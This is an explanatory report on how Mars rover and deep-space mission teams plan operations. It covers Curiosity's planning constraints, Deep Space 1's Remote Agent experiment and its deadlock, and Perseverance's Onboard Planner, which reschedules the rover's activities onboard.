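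Gaines and colleagues estimated that Curiosity had enough spare energy and idle waking time at Pahrump Hills for another 72 hours of work over 19 sols, or nearly four hours a sol. The other two periods they studied, each 24 sols long, had room for another 62 and 70 hours. The researchers were looking for ways to let rovers make more decisions, so they had a reason to look for waste. Their estimate also leaves out the staff effort needed to plan the extra work. Several of the 13 staff they interviewed blamed much of the unused capacity on the effort of producing commands, which better margins alone would not have removed.

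A rover running a master sequence still makes some decisions within an activity. Curiosity can navigate around obstacles, and its navigation software ended one drive in 2015 early because of a large rock. However, the rover cannot use the time saved to start the next observation early, or drop a minor observation to save energy for a drive. People make those choices the day before, using forecasts of how the sol will go.

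### When Mars time and the working day drift apart

The best time to plan is during the Martian night, after the rover has sent its end-of-day data and before it wakes for new commands. Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, that period starts about 40 minutes later every day. A team that begins at 8:00 on Monday would begin at 8:40 on Tuesday, and would return to an 8:00 start after about five weeks. Keeping this schedule, known as working on Mars time, is exhausting. Gaines, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in a shorter paper also called *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, report that the Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity missions kept it up only for their first three months.

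Staff then return to working days on Earth, which drift in and out of alignment with the rover's day. Suppose the rover's end-of-day data reach California at 6 p.m. on Monday, and it can next receive commands at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. A team that worked through the night could have commands ready by then, but one that arrives at 8 a.m. has to wait one sol, until about 9:40 a.m. on Wednesday, when the data behind its plan are almost 40 hours old.

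An earlier plan must therefore cover the rover's Tuesday, and the team usually keeps the rover where it is. If it drove, the team would have to plan Wednesday using pictures of the place the rover had left. Curiosity's staff call such days restricted sols. Weekends have a similar effect because one plan has to cover several sols.

At Pahrump Hills, seven of the nine planning shifts fell in a restricted period. The rover made little progress towards its science goals on five of the 19 sols, because it had driven under a plan covering several sols and the team had not yet seen where it was. The next stretch happened to begin just after a restricted period, and only four of its 20 shifts were restricted. Perseverance's team can forecast restricted sols quite accurately, since they depend mostly on the calendar. Sun and colleagues report that the team expected them to make up 21%, 38% and 42%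 of its first three campaigns, and the actual shares were 18%, 39% and 42%.

Late data can create the same difficulty on an ordinary working day. On Monday, 30 March 2026, Curiosity's data did not arrive in time for planning, and the team had to write a two-sol plan without knowing exactly where the rover was. Schwenzer, who led the geology group that day, describes in *Mars Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852–4858* (2026) how the team used AEGIS, software that lets the rover choose a rock for ChemCam. The team normally uses AEGIS for an extra measurement after a drive. This time it requested two laser measurements, leaving only the choice of rock to the software, and filled much of the remaining time with observations that do not depend on the rover's exact position, such as films of dust devils.

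### From sixteen hours to under six

A shorter planning shift means fewer restricted sols because it fits into the working day more often. If data arrive at 11 a.m., a seven-hour shift ends at 6 p.m., but a 16-hour process would run until 3 a.m.

| Mission and date | Time needed to prepare a plan |
|---|---|
| Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, at landing | 16 hours, shared by two teams |
| Curiosity, 2020 | 7 hours, one team |
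| Perseverance, target set in 2018 | 5 hours |
| Perseverance, November 2024 | 6.5 hours on average |
| Perseverance, March 2025, single-sol plans | under 6 hours on average |

The 6.5-hour figure comes from Moffi and colleagues, and the others come from Hazelrig and colleagues. The last two rows may not be directly comparable, since the earlier average seems to include plans for several sols, which take longer. Curiosity's planning time fell by nine hours while the rover was still following fixed schedules, so better tools and experience can save a lot of time without changing who decides what. Perseverance's engineers had to rebuild most of their tools. Four months before landing, they still needed more than two hours to bundle each set of commands for uplink.

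Faster software does not settle disagreements about what the rover should do. Rover staff described communication between people as a large part of the work, both in interviews with Gaines and colleagues and in interviews with Chan and colleagues.

### Ten operators on how a plan comes about

Chan and colleagues studied how people communicate their intentions to one another, so that designers could later build software that receives intentions from people. They interviewed ten operators for 45 to 90 minutes each, about ten hours in total. All ten had worked on Curiosity, and six also on Perseverance. Seven counted as veterans, seven had coordinating roles, and nine worked at JPL.

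The researchers transcribed the interviews and picked out passages about planning and negotiation. They sorted these using grounded theory, which builds categories by repeatedly comparing passages rather than starting with a fixed list. They counted a pattern only if it recurred across interviews, although the paper gives the threshold as "more than three" experiences in one place and at least three in another. They identified 14 functions that people perform during planning and grouped them under three themes.

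| Theme | Share of quotations | What these people do |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Knowledge Gluers | 28.09% | Tell colleagues who rotate in and out what has happened and why |
| Bridge Builders | 40.45% | Carry requests and reasons between scientists and engineers |
| Efficiency Optimizers | 31.46% | Keep attention on what the team must settle before its deadline |

One of the Bridge Builders' functions is the "Intent Translator", who expresses scientific requests so that engineers understand their purpose. An operator who does this said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication", and described thinking hard about the wording. Another is the "Day Trader", who foresees an argument and proposes a compromise early enough for everyone to get something. Among the Efficiency Optimizers, the "Urgency Umpire" might insist on one observation because the team will need its result for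 a decision the next morning. The missions created some of the formal roles for this work only months after operations began, when the need became obvious.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because they match counts of 25, 36 and 28 out of only 89 quotations. They measure how often a subject came up, which need not reflect how much time it takes or how much it matters. Seven of the ten interviewees also coordinated other people's work, so they could be expected to talk about coordination a lot. Still, the staff interviewed by Gaines and colleagues, including five scientists and three rover drivers, also named communication as a major influence on how much the rover achieved.

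### Can scientists say in advance what they want?

Chan and colleagues conclude from these interviews that intent is "emergent". In the planning they studied, scientists began with rough ideas of what was worth observing and what the rover had the resources to do. They refined those ideas as data arrived, engineers worked out the limits, and colleagues compared possible plans. Chan and colleagues write that research on automated planning tends to assume people can state their intent completely before the software starts work. They argue that a system built on this assumption requires information the team does not yet have.

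Suppose a scientist wants a large panorama of a cliff and a laser measurement of a pale vein, and rates both as essential. A simulation then shows that the rover cannot do both and still drive. The scientist realises that four pictures of the cliff would be enough, so the team replaces the panorama with those and keeps the laser measurement and the drive. A form filled in that morning would have listed both observations as essential without mentioning that four pictures would do, and a rover choosing between them on its own might have dropped the wrong one.

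The Curiosity team has also made larger changes to its plans. In 2015 the rover was on its way to Logan Pass when the team noticed unusual rock shapes in a hillside and sent it to inspect them. A few weeks later, at Marias Pass, the instruments showed unexpectedly high silica and hydrogen at places the rover had already left, and the team drove it back. These cases only partly support Chan and colleagues' claim that people also discover their aims by discussing options, because here new evidence from Mars changed the scientists' aims. A team could write down a general rule such as "stop for unusual silica", but the team would still have to weigh each detour against the extra days and wheel wear.

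Gaines and colleagues worked through Curiosity's plans and reports sol by sol and found it hard to tell what many activities were for. The reports usually gave a reason for an activity but often did not connect it to the wider aims of the campaign. The team may never have worked out that connection, or everybody may have known it without writing it down. Some staff asked for better ways to record intent, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

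The interviews have a similar weakness, because people in conventional planning can keep revising until the uplink and so have little reason to state their wishes early. Their intent would seem to emerge gradually even if they could have stated it at the start of the day. Chan and colleagues did not ask anyone to instruct an autonomous system. Only one of their interviewees came from outside JPL, so they heard little from the scientists around the world whose intent is at issue.

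Engineers who introduced such a system on Perseverance came to nearly the opposite view. "Luckily, users already know what they want," Hazelrig and colleagues write, and the trick is to get them to say so at the start. Their planning tool asks operators for limits, such as the earliest and latest time for an observation, and operators could practise with it before the rover's software took control of timing. Waldram (2025) reports in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that more than 150 staff trained and that the team had written 257 plans this way by late January 2025. That is much more practical experience than ten interviews provide, but the claim about users comes from the system's developers, who offer no measurements to support it.

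The two groups are partly discussing different decisions. According to Waldram, the developers promised scientists before the change, among other things, that the software would adjust only when activities ran and that people would keep control of their content. Operators also write the limits during the planning shift, after much of the discussion that Chan and colleagues describe. Perseverance's experience shows that a team can state its timing requirements for the next sol or few sols, but it gives little evidence about whether scientists could rank observations for a place they have not yet seen.

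The teams knew roughly what timing they wanted, but they learned how much they could give up only by using the system. The developers were afraid of breaking promises to scientists, so at first the software kept only the times that were permitted for every activity in a group. This proved too restrictive, and the teams turned out to be willing to accept something "close enough".

*Self-reliant rovers for increased mission productivity* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which members of Curiosity's science team explored an area on Earth with a research rover designed to need less help from operators. The rover stayed highly productive with limited communication. This suggests that scientists can give useful guidance in advance, at least in a simulated campaign run by the system's designers. But a productive rover may still make choices that its scientists would have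 rejected. A more direct test would be to have scientists rank their observations before they see any simulated plan, then compare that ranking with the plan they finally approve. Neither Chan and colleagues nor the Perseverance engineers report such a comparison.

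## Deep Space 1: commanding by goals and reporting by tones

Mars rover teams write each day's commands on Earth. For parts of one week in May 1999, NASA instead sent goals to its Deep Space 1 probe, and onboard software named Remote Agent worked out the commands. NASA had launched the probe the previous October to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. During the Remote Agent test, the spacecraft was more than 96.5 million kilometres away, according to NASA, so a signal took about 5.4 minutes each way. The mission also tested a way of reporting to Earth with a handful of radio tones.

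### From a goal to a command

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the project's validation report, describes Remote Agent's three main parts in detail. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software. The diagnosis software, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, inferred what had failed and recommended a repair.

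The list of goals for the experiment had only two entries: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The first goal became action as follows:

1. A small program, the mission manager, selected the goals for the coming period and passed them to the planner.
2. The planner's model specified that determining the orbit required pictures of certain asteroids, which serve as landmarks. The planner got the list of asteroids from the navigation software.
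3. The planner scheduled the pictures. Because the camera had to face each asteroid, it also scheduled a turn, using an estimate of the turn's length from the software that controls the spacecraft's orientation.
4. The executive started each task when its conditions were met. It split "take navigation pictures" into single camera commands and checked that the camera stayed on throughout.
5. Livingstone tracked every command and predicted what the sensors should show next. After a command to switch on the camera, for example, one sensor should report a closed switch and another a flow of current.

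When the readings did not match the prediction, Livingstone looked for the most likely fault and the easiest repair, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. Because the plan contained enough slack, the executive could try the repair without abandoning the plan. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken part.

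Writing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's 20-megahertz processor, long enough for a signal to travel to Earth and back five to eight times. Onboard planning therefore saved the time people would have needed to diagnose the fault, write new commands, check them and wait for an antenna, rather than the signal's travel time. Bernard and colleagues concede that the planner was too slow for situations that call for a response within seconds or a few minutes, which the executive and Livingstone handled instead.

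### What people could send, and what they left open

Operators did not have to choose between full control and none. Remote Agent accepted instructions at six levels of detail:

| Level | What people sent | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single commands | Flight software ran them without the executive |
| 2 | A command sequence | The executive ran it |
| 3 | A finished plan | The executive carried it out |
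| 4 | A finished plan, in the form of goals | The planner checked it and passed it on |
| 5 | A plan with some goals not worked out | The planner filled in the rest |
| 6 | Goals | The planner wrote the whole plan |

At level 6 the software could choose the order and timing of tasks, respond to faults, and drop low-priority pictures that did not fit. It controlled only the ion engine, the camera, navigation, orientation and some power switches. The team set up the goals so that the spacecraft would point either its main antenna at Earth or its camera at an asteroid, with its solar panels facing the Sun throughout. The planner also had to keep power use below a limit that operators had forecast. While a plan was running, people could still change later goals, send single commands, or tell Livingstone that a part was working again.

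In March 1999 the mission's managers decided that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because they were worried about the camera's temperature. The team enforced this limit with one of the experiment's simulated faults, in which false sensor readings made the camera's switch appear stuck in the "on" position. They left the fault active for the whole run, and Remote Agent kept the camera on because its model showed the switch as broken. This meant the team did not have to write and test a new rule.

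### Ways to stop the software

A single command, from the ground or from the onboard fault protection, would disable Remote Agent completely. All its messages passed through a small program that belonged to the ordinary flight software and could cut it off. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) calls this an important factor in convincing the mission's managers that controllers could easily regain control of the spacecraft.

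Remote Agent reacted to faults at slightly lower thresholds than fault protection did, so it had the first chance to repair them. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault.

Onboard fault protection mattered more than the stop command from Earth, which needed more than five minutes to arrive. The spacecraft could not communicate with Earth while its camera was pointing at an asteroid, so only fault protection could have intervened then.

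### The run that stopped halfway

The team had planned to start with a 12-hour trial of a plan written on the ground, and only then move to onboard planning. On 6 May an unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. Because of an asteroid flyby in July, managers left one week for the experiment, so the team went straight to a two-day run with onboard planning.

A telemetry packet confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May, that the run had started. A graph of the onboard planner's progress soon showed that it was unexpectedly abandoning partial plans and trying again far more often than a copy on the ground had done the day before, on what appeared to be the same problem. The onboard planner still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the file of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the two planners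 had been working on different problems. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes. The incident also shows that even a perfect copy of the software can give the wrong forecast if its inputs are out of date.

The run then went as planned until about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when the team realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop. To notice a missing command, the staff on duty had to know when to expect it, and the team had prepared a file of predicted events for them.

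Remote Agent sent a packet for each significant event, and its parts sent regular heartbeat messages. From these the team could tell that the software was still running but had stopped advancing through the plan. They could also rule out an aborted plan or a single unsent command. One display was less helpful because it could not account for missing packets and showed the wrong completion status for some tasks.

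None of the automatic safeguards had reacted. The spacecraft was healthy, so fault protection had nothing to respond to, and Livingstone's models described switches, valves and thrusters, not the executive, where the fault was. The team sent the executive single commands to collect more information, then ended the experiment. By its own estimate, the team had met about 70% of its objectives.

### Two tasks waiting for each other

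By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause. Two tasks in the executive took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other before it continued. A counter recorded the signals, so that a task would not go to sleep if one had arrived while it was busy. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty lines, which allowed this order of events:

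1. The first task checks the counter, finds no new signal and is about to go to sleep.
2. Before it does, the second task sends its signal, and the counter goes up.
3. The first task has already made its check, so it goes to sleep and waits for another signal.
4. The second task waits for a reply, which the first task will send only after it wakes.

Neither task can ever continue, which is called deadlock. A critical section prevents this by making the check and going to sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt, but the programmers had left it out.

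The error occurs only if a signal arrives in the very short time between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues report that it did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on the flight system testbed. Nicola Muscettola, a team member, told McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but this estimate applies to the flight only if the flight resembles the trials. Testers neither control nor see the timing of tasks, which depends on everything else the computer is doing, so many runs on the same testbed can repeat much the same timing. Havelund and colleagues write that testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

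The team had also concentrated on other risks. Its formal tests examined the models of the spacecraft and exercised the executive's underlying code only as a side effect. A fault might have forced the planner to produce a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day run, so engineers identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at and around them. These tests exposed two new bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared procedures for that case. Nobody had similarly identified the moments at which two tasks in the executive might interfere with each other.

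### An error that someone had found before

NASA had already tried a method for finding such collisions in Remote Agent's software. A model checker explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues used one to examine part of the executive and found five errors. In one of them, a task checked for changes, found none and went to sleep, missing a change that occurred between the check and the sleep. The later deadlock had the same pattern. They recommended a critical section to fix the error. The code that failed in flight was in a different part of the executive and was written after the study ended.

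The researchers were evaluating their method. Checking everything was not their task, and they did not have the staff to do it. Building the simplified version took about 12 working weeks because they had to translate the code by hand.

After the deadlock, the project gave the same group the source code, without the location of the error, to see how quickly they could find it. They received the code on Friday, and by Sunday morning their model showed the deadlock. The trial was not completely blind, because they had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997 while reading the code. The model checker then proved that the suspicious lines could block. The 1997 result is therefore better evidence for the method than the speed of the second search, since that study found the errors before anyone knew they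 were there.

### Flying again without the repair

The team wrote a patch for the deadlock and, overnight, designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. On Wednesday the mission's managers approved the run but refused to send the patch, because it had not been tested enough. They chose to risk the deadlock, which was unlikely to recur within six hours, rather than send a patch that might contain an unknown error. The team also prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the deadlock returned.

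Remote Agent's developers had been making the same choice for months. From January 1999, a board of senior staff voted on every proposed change to the code. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, because each change would have required another round of tests. Often the board left an error in place and restricted the experiment to avoid triggering it.

The second run began at 7:15 a.m. on Friday, 21 May. When the ion engine was due to start, a message about its state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, which left Remote Agent with an incorrect estimate of the engine's state. The error turned out to be harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives. The team never found out why the message was lost. They had known beforehand that a lost message could cause such an error and that repeating the readings at intervals would prevent it, but had judged this fix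 to be beyond the scope of an experiment.

Bernard and colleagues report that Remote Agent achieved 100% of its objectives. The objectives were abilities, such as writing a new plan after a failure, and the software demonstrated them during a quiet part of the cruise, with faults the team had chosen. The two runs offer little evidence of how often it would have failed over months of ordinary use.

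### Four tones and silence

Remote Agent's reports averaged only 10 bits per second, but someone still had to receive and read them. The Beacon Monitor experiment, also on Deep Space 1, tested how little a spacecraft could send while still letting people know when to pay attention. Onboard software assessed the spacecraft's condition and transmitted one of four tones, each with an agreed meaning.

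| Signal | Condition of the spacecraft | What the ground should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Everything is working as expected | Nothing |
| Yellow | Something interesting but not urgent has happened, such as a device reset | Arrange a contact when convenient |
| Orange | Something important needs attention | Make contact within a set time, before conditions worsen or data are lost |
| Red | A serious fault that the spacecraft cannot repair | Make contact immediately |
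| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna is pointing elsewhere, or the spacecraft has failed | Find out which |

A tone chosen from four carries 2 bits of information. If a station listens for 1,000 seconds to identify it, the station receives 2 bits in the time that Remote Agent's telemetry would have delivered 10,000. But the signal can be extremely faint, because the receiver only has to determine which of four frequencies is present and can add up the energy at each over many minutes. A smaller antenna is therefore enough, and the large dishes are needed only when the tone indicates that a full contact is needed. The spacecraft then sends a summary that its software has been compiling, with most of the detail from periods when readings were unusual.

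A tone indicates how urgently the spacecraft needs attention, but not why. A red tone might mean a dead battery or a stuck valve, and operators cannot prepare a repair until the summary arrives. They also rely on the spacecraft to judge its own condition. A false red wastes some antenna time, but a false green is worse because it leads people not to look. During Remote Agent's deadlock, fault protection had detected nothing wrong, so a tone based on its findings would probably have been green while the engine ran on past its planned stop.

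New Horizons later used tones in routine operations. On its way to Pluto, it spent 1,873 days in hibernation between 2007 and 2014. About once a week it sent a green tone if all was well or a red one if its software had found a problem, and about once a month it sent fuller telemetry. Ground stations listened only at the scheduled times, so news of a fault could be a week old, plus the up to four and a half hours the signal took to reach Earth. This delay was acceptable because a hibernating spacecraft does very little, and a fault that fault protection could contain would seldom get worse within a week.

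### Twelve years on an Earth satellite

Onboard planning first became routine in Earth orbit, on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner: Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list its planner as having been in operational use for over 12 years between 2003 and 2017, and Remote Agent as a 48-hour demonstration. That was the demonstration's planned length; McHale's figures for the two runs add up to 35 hours. Scientists and operators sent Earth Observing-1 prioritized requests for pictures. Software on the satellite could examine a new picture for signs of an eruption or a flood, and the planner could then replace a less important observation with another look at the same place.

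A mistake by this planner was easier to correct than one on Deep Space 1. The satellite orbited about 700 kilometres up, so signals took only milliseconds, and it passed over ground stations several times a day. It was out of contact for most of every orbit, so people still could not approve each decision, but they could see a bad choice within hours and send new instructions. On Deep Space 1, the light delay would have added only 11 minutes to such a correction. Access to antennas made a larger difference, because a deep-space mission has to share the few dishes that can reach it.

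Mistakes also did less harm on Earth Observing-1. It was a technology test that had completed its main mission before the planner took over, and a poor decision usually meant losing one picture of a place the satellite would pass again. Reich and Chien point out that Perseverance, whose planner also schedules its activities, is a far more complex and valuable mission, that a rover's surroundings vary more than an orbit does, and that its activities are harder to predict. Engineers had tested the satellite's planner mainly on expected situations and variations of them, and Perseverance's engineers decided that this would not be enough for a rover.

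## Perseverance's Onboard Planner: how the rover reschedules its own day

Since 5 October 2023, software called the Onboard Planner has decided when NASA's Perseverance rover starts each activity and when it sleeps. Operators still choose the activities and write the commands for each one. This is a narrower job than Remote Agent's, but the Onboard Planner has done it for years on a working mission.

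### Why operators padded every activity

When activities have fixed start times, an overrun can do more damage than an early finish. A drive that runs past its slot can cancel the next observation and anything that depends on it, and the team must then find out where the plan failed before writing the next one. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) report in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that operators set durations long enough that such cancellations occur in fewer than one plan in 100.

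As a result, groups of activities on Curiosity ended more than 20% early on average, according to the same paper. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) gives the figure as 28%. Both papers cite the same study of Curiosity, so the difference probably comes from different ways of counting.

Waiting also takes energy. Perseverance uses more power just by being awake than its generator supplies, so it naps during the day to recharge. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that on sol 1170 of Curiosity's mission, operators dropped the disposal of a rock sample and shortened some weather measurements because of a forecast of low battery charge. According to JPL (2024), Perseverance had to get more done per sol than Curiosity, and onboard scheduling was part of the solution.

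### What the plan file contains

Operators now uplink a plan file instead of a master sequence. It can hold up to 100 activities, each linked to a command sequence that people have written. For each activity, the file specifies:

- the earliest and latest times it may run, and when the rover must cut it short
- how long it should take, and how much power and data it should need
- its priority
- whether it is mandatory or optional, meaning that the rover runs it only if resources allow
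- which other activities must come first
- which parts of the rover it needs, so that two activities do not claim the same part at once

The file also sets limits for the whole plan, such as how low the battery may run and how much charge must remain when the next plan starts.

This is constraint-based planning. Operators state the conditions that a schedule must meet, and software looks for start times that meet them. For a drive followed by pictures, the main conditions are:

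earliest start ≤ start of each activity ≤ latest start

start of pictures ≥ start of drive + duration of drive

power in use at any moment ≤ power limit

battery charge at any moment ≥ minimum charge

Many schedules may satisfy the limits in the file, and operators who approve the file approve every one of those schedules. They therefore have to write down every limit that matters. If a picture needs morning light and nobody has written that in the file, a schedule that takes the picture at dusk is also valid.

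An activity may depend on an earlier one that fails or never runs. Parjan and Gaines describe three conditions that operators can place on the earlier activity, and the table shows whether the later activity may still run in each case.

| Condition on the earlier activity | It succeeded | It failed or the rover cut it short | The rover never ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with success | Yes | No | No |
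| Finished | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finished or not scheduled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pictures after a drive should usually require only that the drive has finished, whether or not it succeeded. If the rover stopped halfway, the team needs the pictures even more, to find out where the rover is. Requiring only that the earlier activity has finished keeps activities in order without letting one failure cancel the rest of the day. Operators can also combine conditions, for example by requiring one activity to have succeeded and another to have finished.

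### Placing activities one at a time

The Onboard Planner consists of two programs, a scheduler that writes the schedule and a plan controller that carries it out. The scheduler runs when a new plan takes effect, when the rover wakes, and about once an hour while it is awake. It also runs after certain events, such as an activity failing or ending much earlier or later than expected.

Each time, it works through the activities in order of priority:

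1. It takes the next activity and starts with the period in which operators allow it to run.
2. It removes the times at which a dependency, the power limit or another activity rules it out.
3. It works out how much heating the activity would need.
4. It checks that the rover can be awake at that time and still have enough charge.
5. If a suitable time remains, it places the activity there. Otherwise it leaves the activity out.

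Once the scheduler has placed an activity, it never moves or removes it. Computer scientists call this a greedy method without backtracking, and it can miss a schedule that would fit everything. Suppose a high-priority picture takes 30 minutes and may start at any time from 10:00 to 11:30, while a lower-priority measurement takes an hour and must start at 10:00. If the scheduler puts the picture at 10:00, the measurement no longer fits, although both would fit if the picture started at 11:00. Operators need to know the software's search order to anticipate such conflicts.

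To save more computing time, the scheduler considers only some activities at a time and adds others as the rover completes them. The engineers had meant to leave this feature for a later release, but tests showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected.

### Heating and sleep

Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the software. Motors and some instruments must stay warm while they work, and warming them beforehand takes longer in the cold morning than in the afternoon. The time and energy an activity needs therefore depend on when it starts. Two activities that use the same part can share the heating if they run close together, so moving one can increase the heating the other needs.

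The scheduler simplifies the problem by treating temperatures as constant within short intervals, 10 minutes long according to Parjan and Gaines. During the sol, the controller compares the forecast temperatures with the actual ones and can lengthen or shorten the heating.

This flexibility has improved some measurements as well as saving energy. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm, has a minimum working temperature and a slightly different ideal one. When start times were fixed, operators scheduled enough heating for a cold day, so the instrument often ended up warmer than ideal. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, explains that the rover can now start heating later on a warm day, or begin the observation as soon as SHERLOC is ready.

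### Changing the schedule while time passes

The scheduler needs several seconds to produce a schedule and can take tens of seconds, so an activity due to start in that time could be missed. The software avoids this with a commit window, a short period starting now in which the scheduler may not place anything new. Activities already in the window pass to the controller, which checks their dependencies and resources and decides whether they can start.

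The engineers considered adjusting the window's length each time, using a forecast of how long the scheduler would run. They kept it fixed because the time gained did not justify the extra software and testing.

The controller runs about once a second and handles most small deviations by shifting start times, without waiting for a new schedule. The engineers call this flexible execution. If the rover is idle and the next activity is allowed to start, the controller pulls it forward. If the activity cannot start yet, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller pushes it back. If the delay gets too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the scheduler tries to find another time for it.

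### How a slow processor shaped the design

The Onboard Planner shares Perseverance's 133-megahertz RAD750 processor with about 90 other tasks. Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. Just 20 activities can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, too many for any computer to check. Better search methods skip most of these orders, but their running time can vary enormously from one plan to the next.

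The scheduler places each activity once, which puts a predictable limit on its computation. The engineers replaced one step that searched for a numerical solution with a table of heating times, then showed that every part of the calculation must end. They aimed to keep each run of the scheduler under 30 seconds.

The engineers also had to decide which tasks could interrupt the scheduler. At low priority, it would finish late and need a longer commit window, so the rover would recover less time, but at high priority it could delay tasks that keep the rover safe. They placed it just above the navigation software, so rescheduling during a drive can briefly delay the rover's choice of route. Flexible execution keeps such delays rare, and a further limit stops the scheduler from running too often.

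Gaines reports that scheduling cycles have averaged 6 seconds in flight. The rover runs about 16 cycles per sol, which take roughly a minute and a half in total.

### An invented sol under both methods

This example sol is invented, except for the drive, which comes from the earlier example of fixed start times. The rover is to drive, photograph its new surroundings, and then film the landscape in case a dust devil passes. All three activities must end by 12:40, when a relay orbiter flies overhead.

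With fixed start times, the drive starts at 10:00 and has 60 minutes, plus 20 of margin and 10 of clean-up. The pictures start at 11:30 and take 20 minutes, and the film starts at 12:00 and takes 30. Ten minutes of padding follow both the pictures and the film.

In the plan file, the drive also starts at 10:00 but may continue until noon. The pictures may start once the drive has finished. The film comes after the pictures and is optional.

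| | Drive takes 45 minutes: fixed times | Drive takes 45 minutes: planner | Drive needs 115 minutes: fixed times | Drive needs 115 minutes: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive ends | 10:45 | 10:45 | 11:20, unfinished | 11:55 |
| Pictures | 11:30–11:50 | 10:45–11:05 | 11:30–11:50 | 11:55–12:15 |
| Film | 12:00–12:30 | 11:05–11:35 | 12:00–12:30 | Dropped |

When the drive ends early, the controller starts the pictures and the film earlier, and the rover finishes at 11:35 instead of staying awake until 12:40. It can sleep for those 65 minutes, minus the time it needs to shut down and wake up.

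The long drive shows the effect of a choice people made in advance. The fixed schedule stops the rover with 35 minutes of driving still to do, but keeps the film. With the planner, the controller delays the pictures because the drive has not finished, and eventually vetoes them, so the scheduler moves them to a later time. After the pictures, only 25 minutes remain for a film that needs 30, so the rover drops it.

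The example assumes that every part is warm and the battery is well charged, and it leaves out the few seconds between activities. Operators using fixed times could have given the drive a longer slot, but then the rover would have waited even longer on sols when the drive went well. With the planner, all the activities share one margin, which the rover uses only where needed.

### Saving energy first, spending it later

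The first release of the software mostly kept activities in the order operators had set and closed the gaps between them. Its engineers called the results "accordion" plans. When the rover finished early, it slept to save energy for later sols, but Parjan and Gaines report that about 20% of the saved energy was lost because the battery had reached its upper limit.

The engineers planned a second release for spring 2024 that would let the rover use saved energy on the same sol. The rover could run optional activities, or extend a drive until it reached a limit on time or energy. The design also included switch groups, in which operators list several versions of an activity and the rover runs a more demanding one if it has the resources.

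A switch group could have helped in the earlier cliff example, where a scientist asked for a large panorama but would have accepted four pictures. Operators could have listed both versions, and the rover would have taken the four pictures if the panorama did not fit. The scientist would still have had to realise beforehand that four pictures were enough.

### The flight record

Reich and Chien give totals up to 29 January 2025, and Chien gives them up to 25 September 2025.

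| Total since 5 October 2023 | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 |
| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Activities requested by operators | 7,810 | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 |

At the earlier date, the number of scheduling cycles per sol had ranged from 5 to 55, with a mean of about 16. The mean hardly changed over the following eight months. Operators requested about 18 activities per sol in both periods, but the rover carried out many more. Gaines counted over 22,000 activities when operators had requested just over 7,000. Most of the others were probably heating and similar support work.

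Gaines also counted five incidents in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's flight software. In two of them, the rover missed planned work. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly because of a software flaw. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and a flaw made the rover reject the plan file. Neither incident stopped the team from using the planner for the next plan.

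The team returned to fixed sequences from 8 November to 1 December 2023, around solar conjunction, which Chien describes as the only reason it ever did so. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how the planner would perform through weeks without contact, when nobody on Earth could correct a mistake.

### How much more does the rover achieve?

According to a paper covered in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026), the software raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. This figure depends on the baseline. A comparison with sols before October 2023 would also include the effects of new terrain, an ageing rover and shorter planning shifts. A comparison with the forecast in each plan would make the software look better whenever operators had been too pessimistic.

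Simulating the same plans with and without the planner would best isolate its effect, provided the simulation behaved like Mars. Before the planner took control, engineers did this with plans from sols 385 to 410, a period of rapid driving, to compare the distances driven.

Chien gives a smaller figure that is easier to interpret. The optional activities the rover successfully ran added about 7.7% to the other activities operators had requested. It ran 96% of its optional activities over more than 300 sols, starting on sol 1319, in about November 2024. Chien calls the analysis informal, and the 7.7% may be too high because operators might have included some of the optional activities in a fixed plan anyway. A short film also counts as much as a long measurement in this figure.

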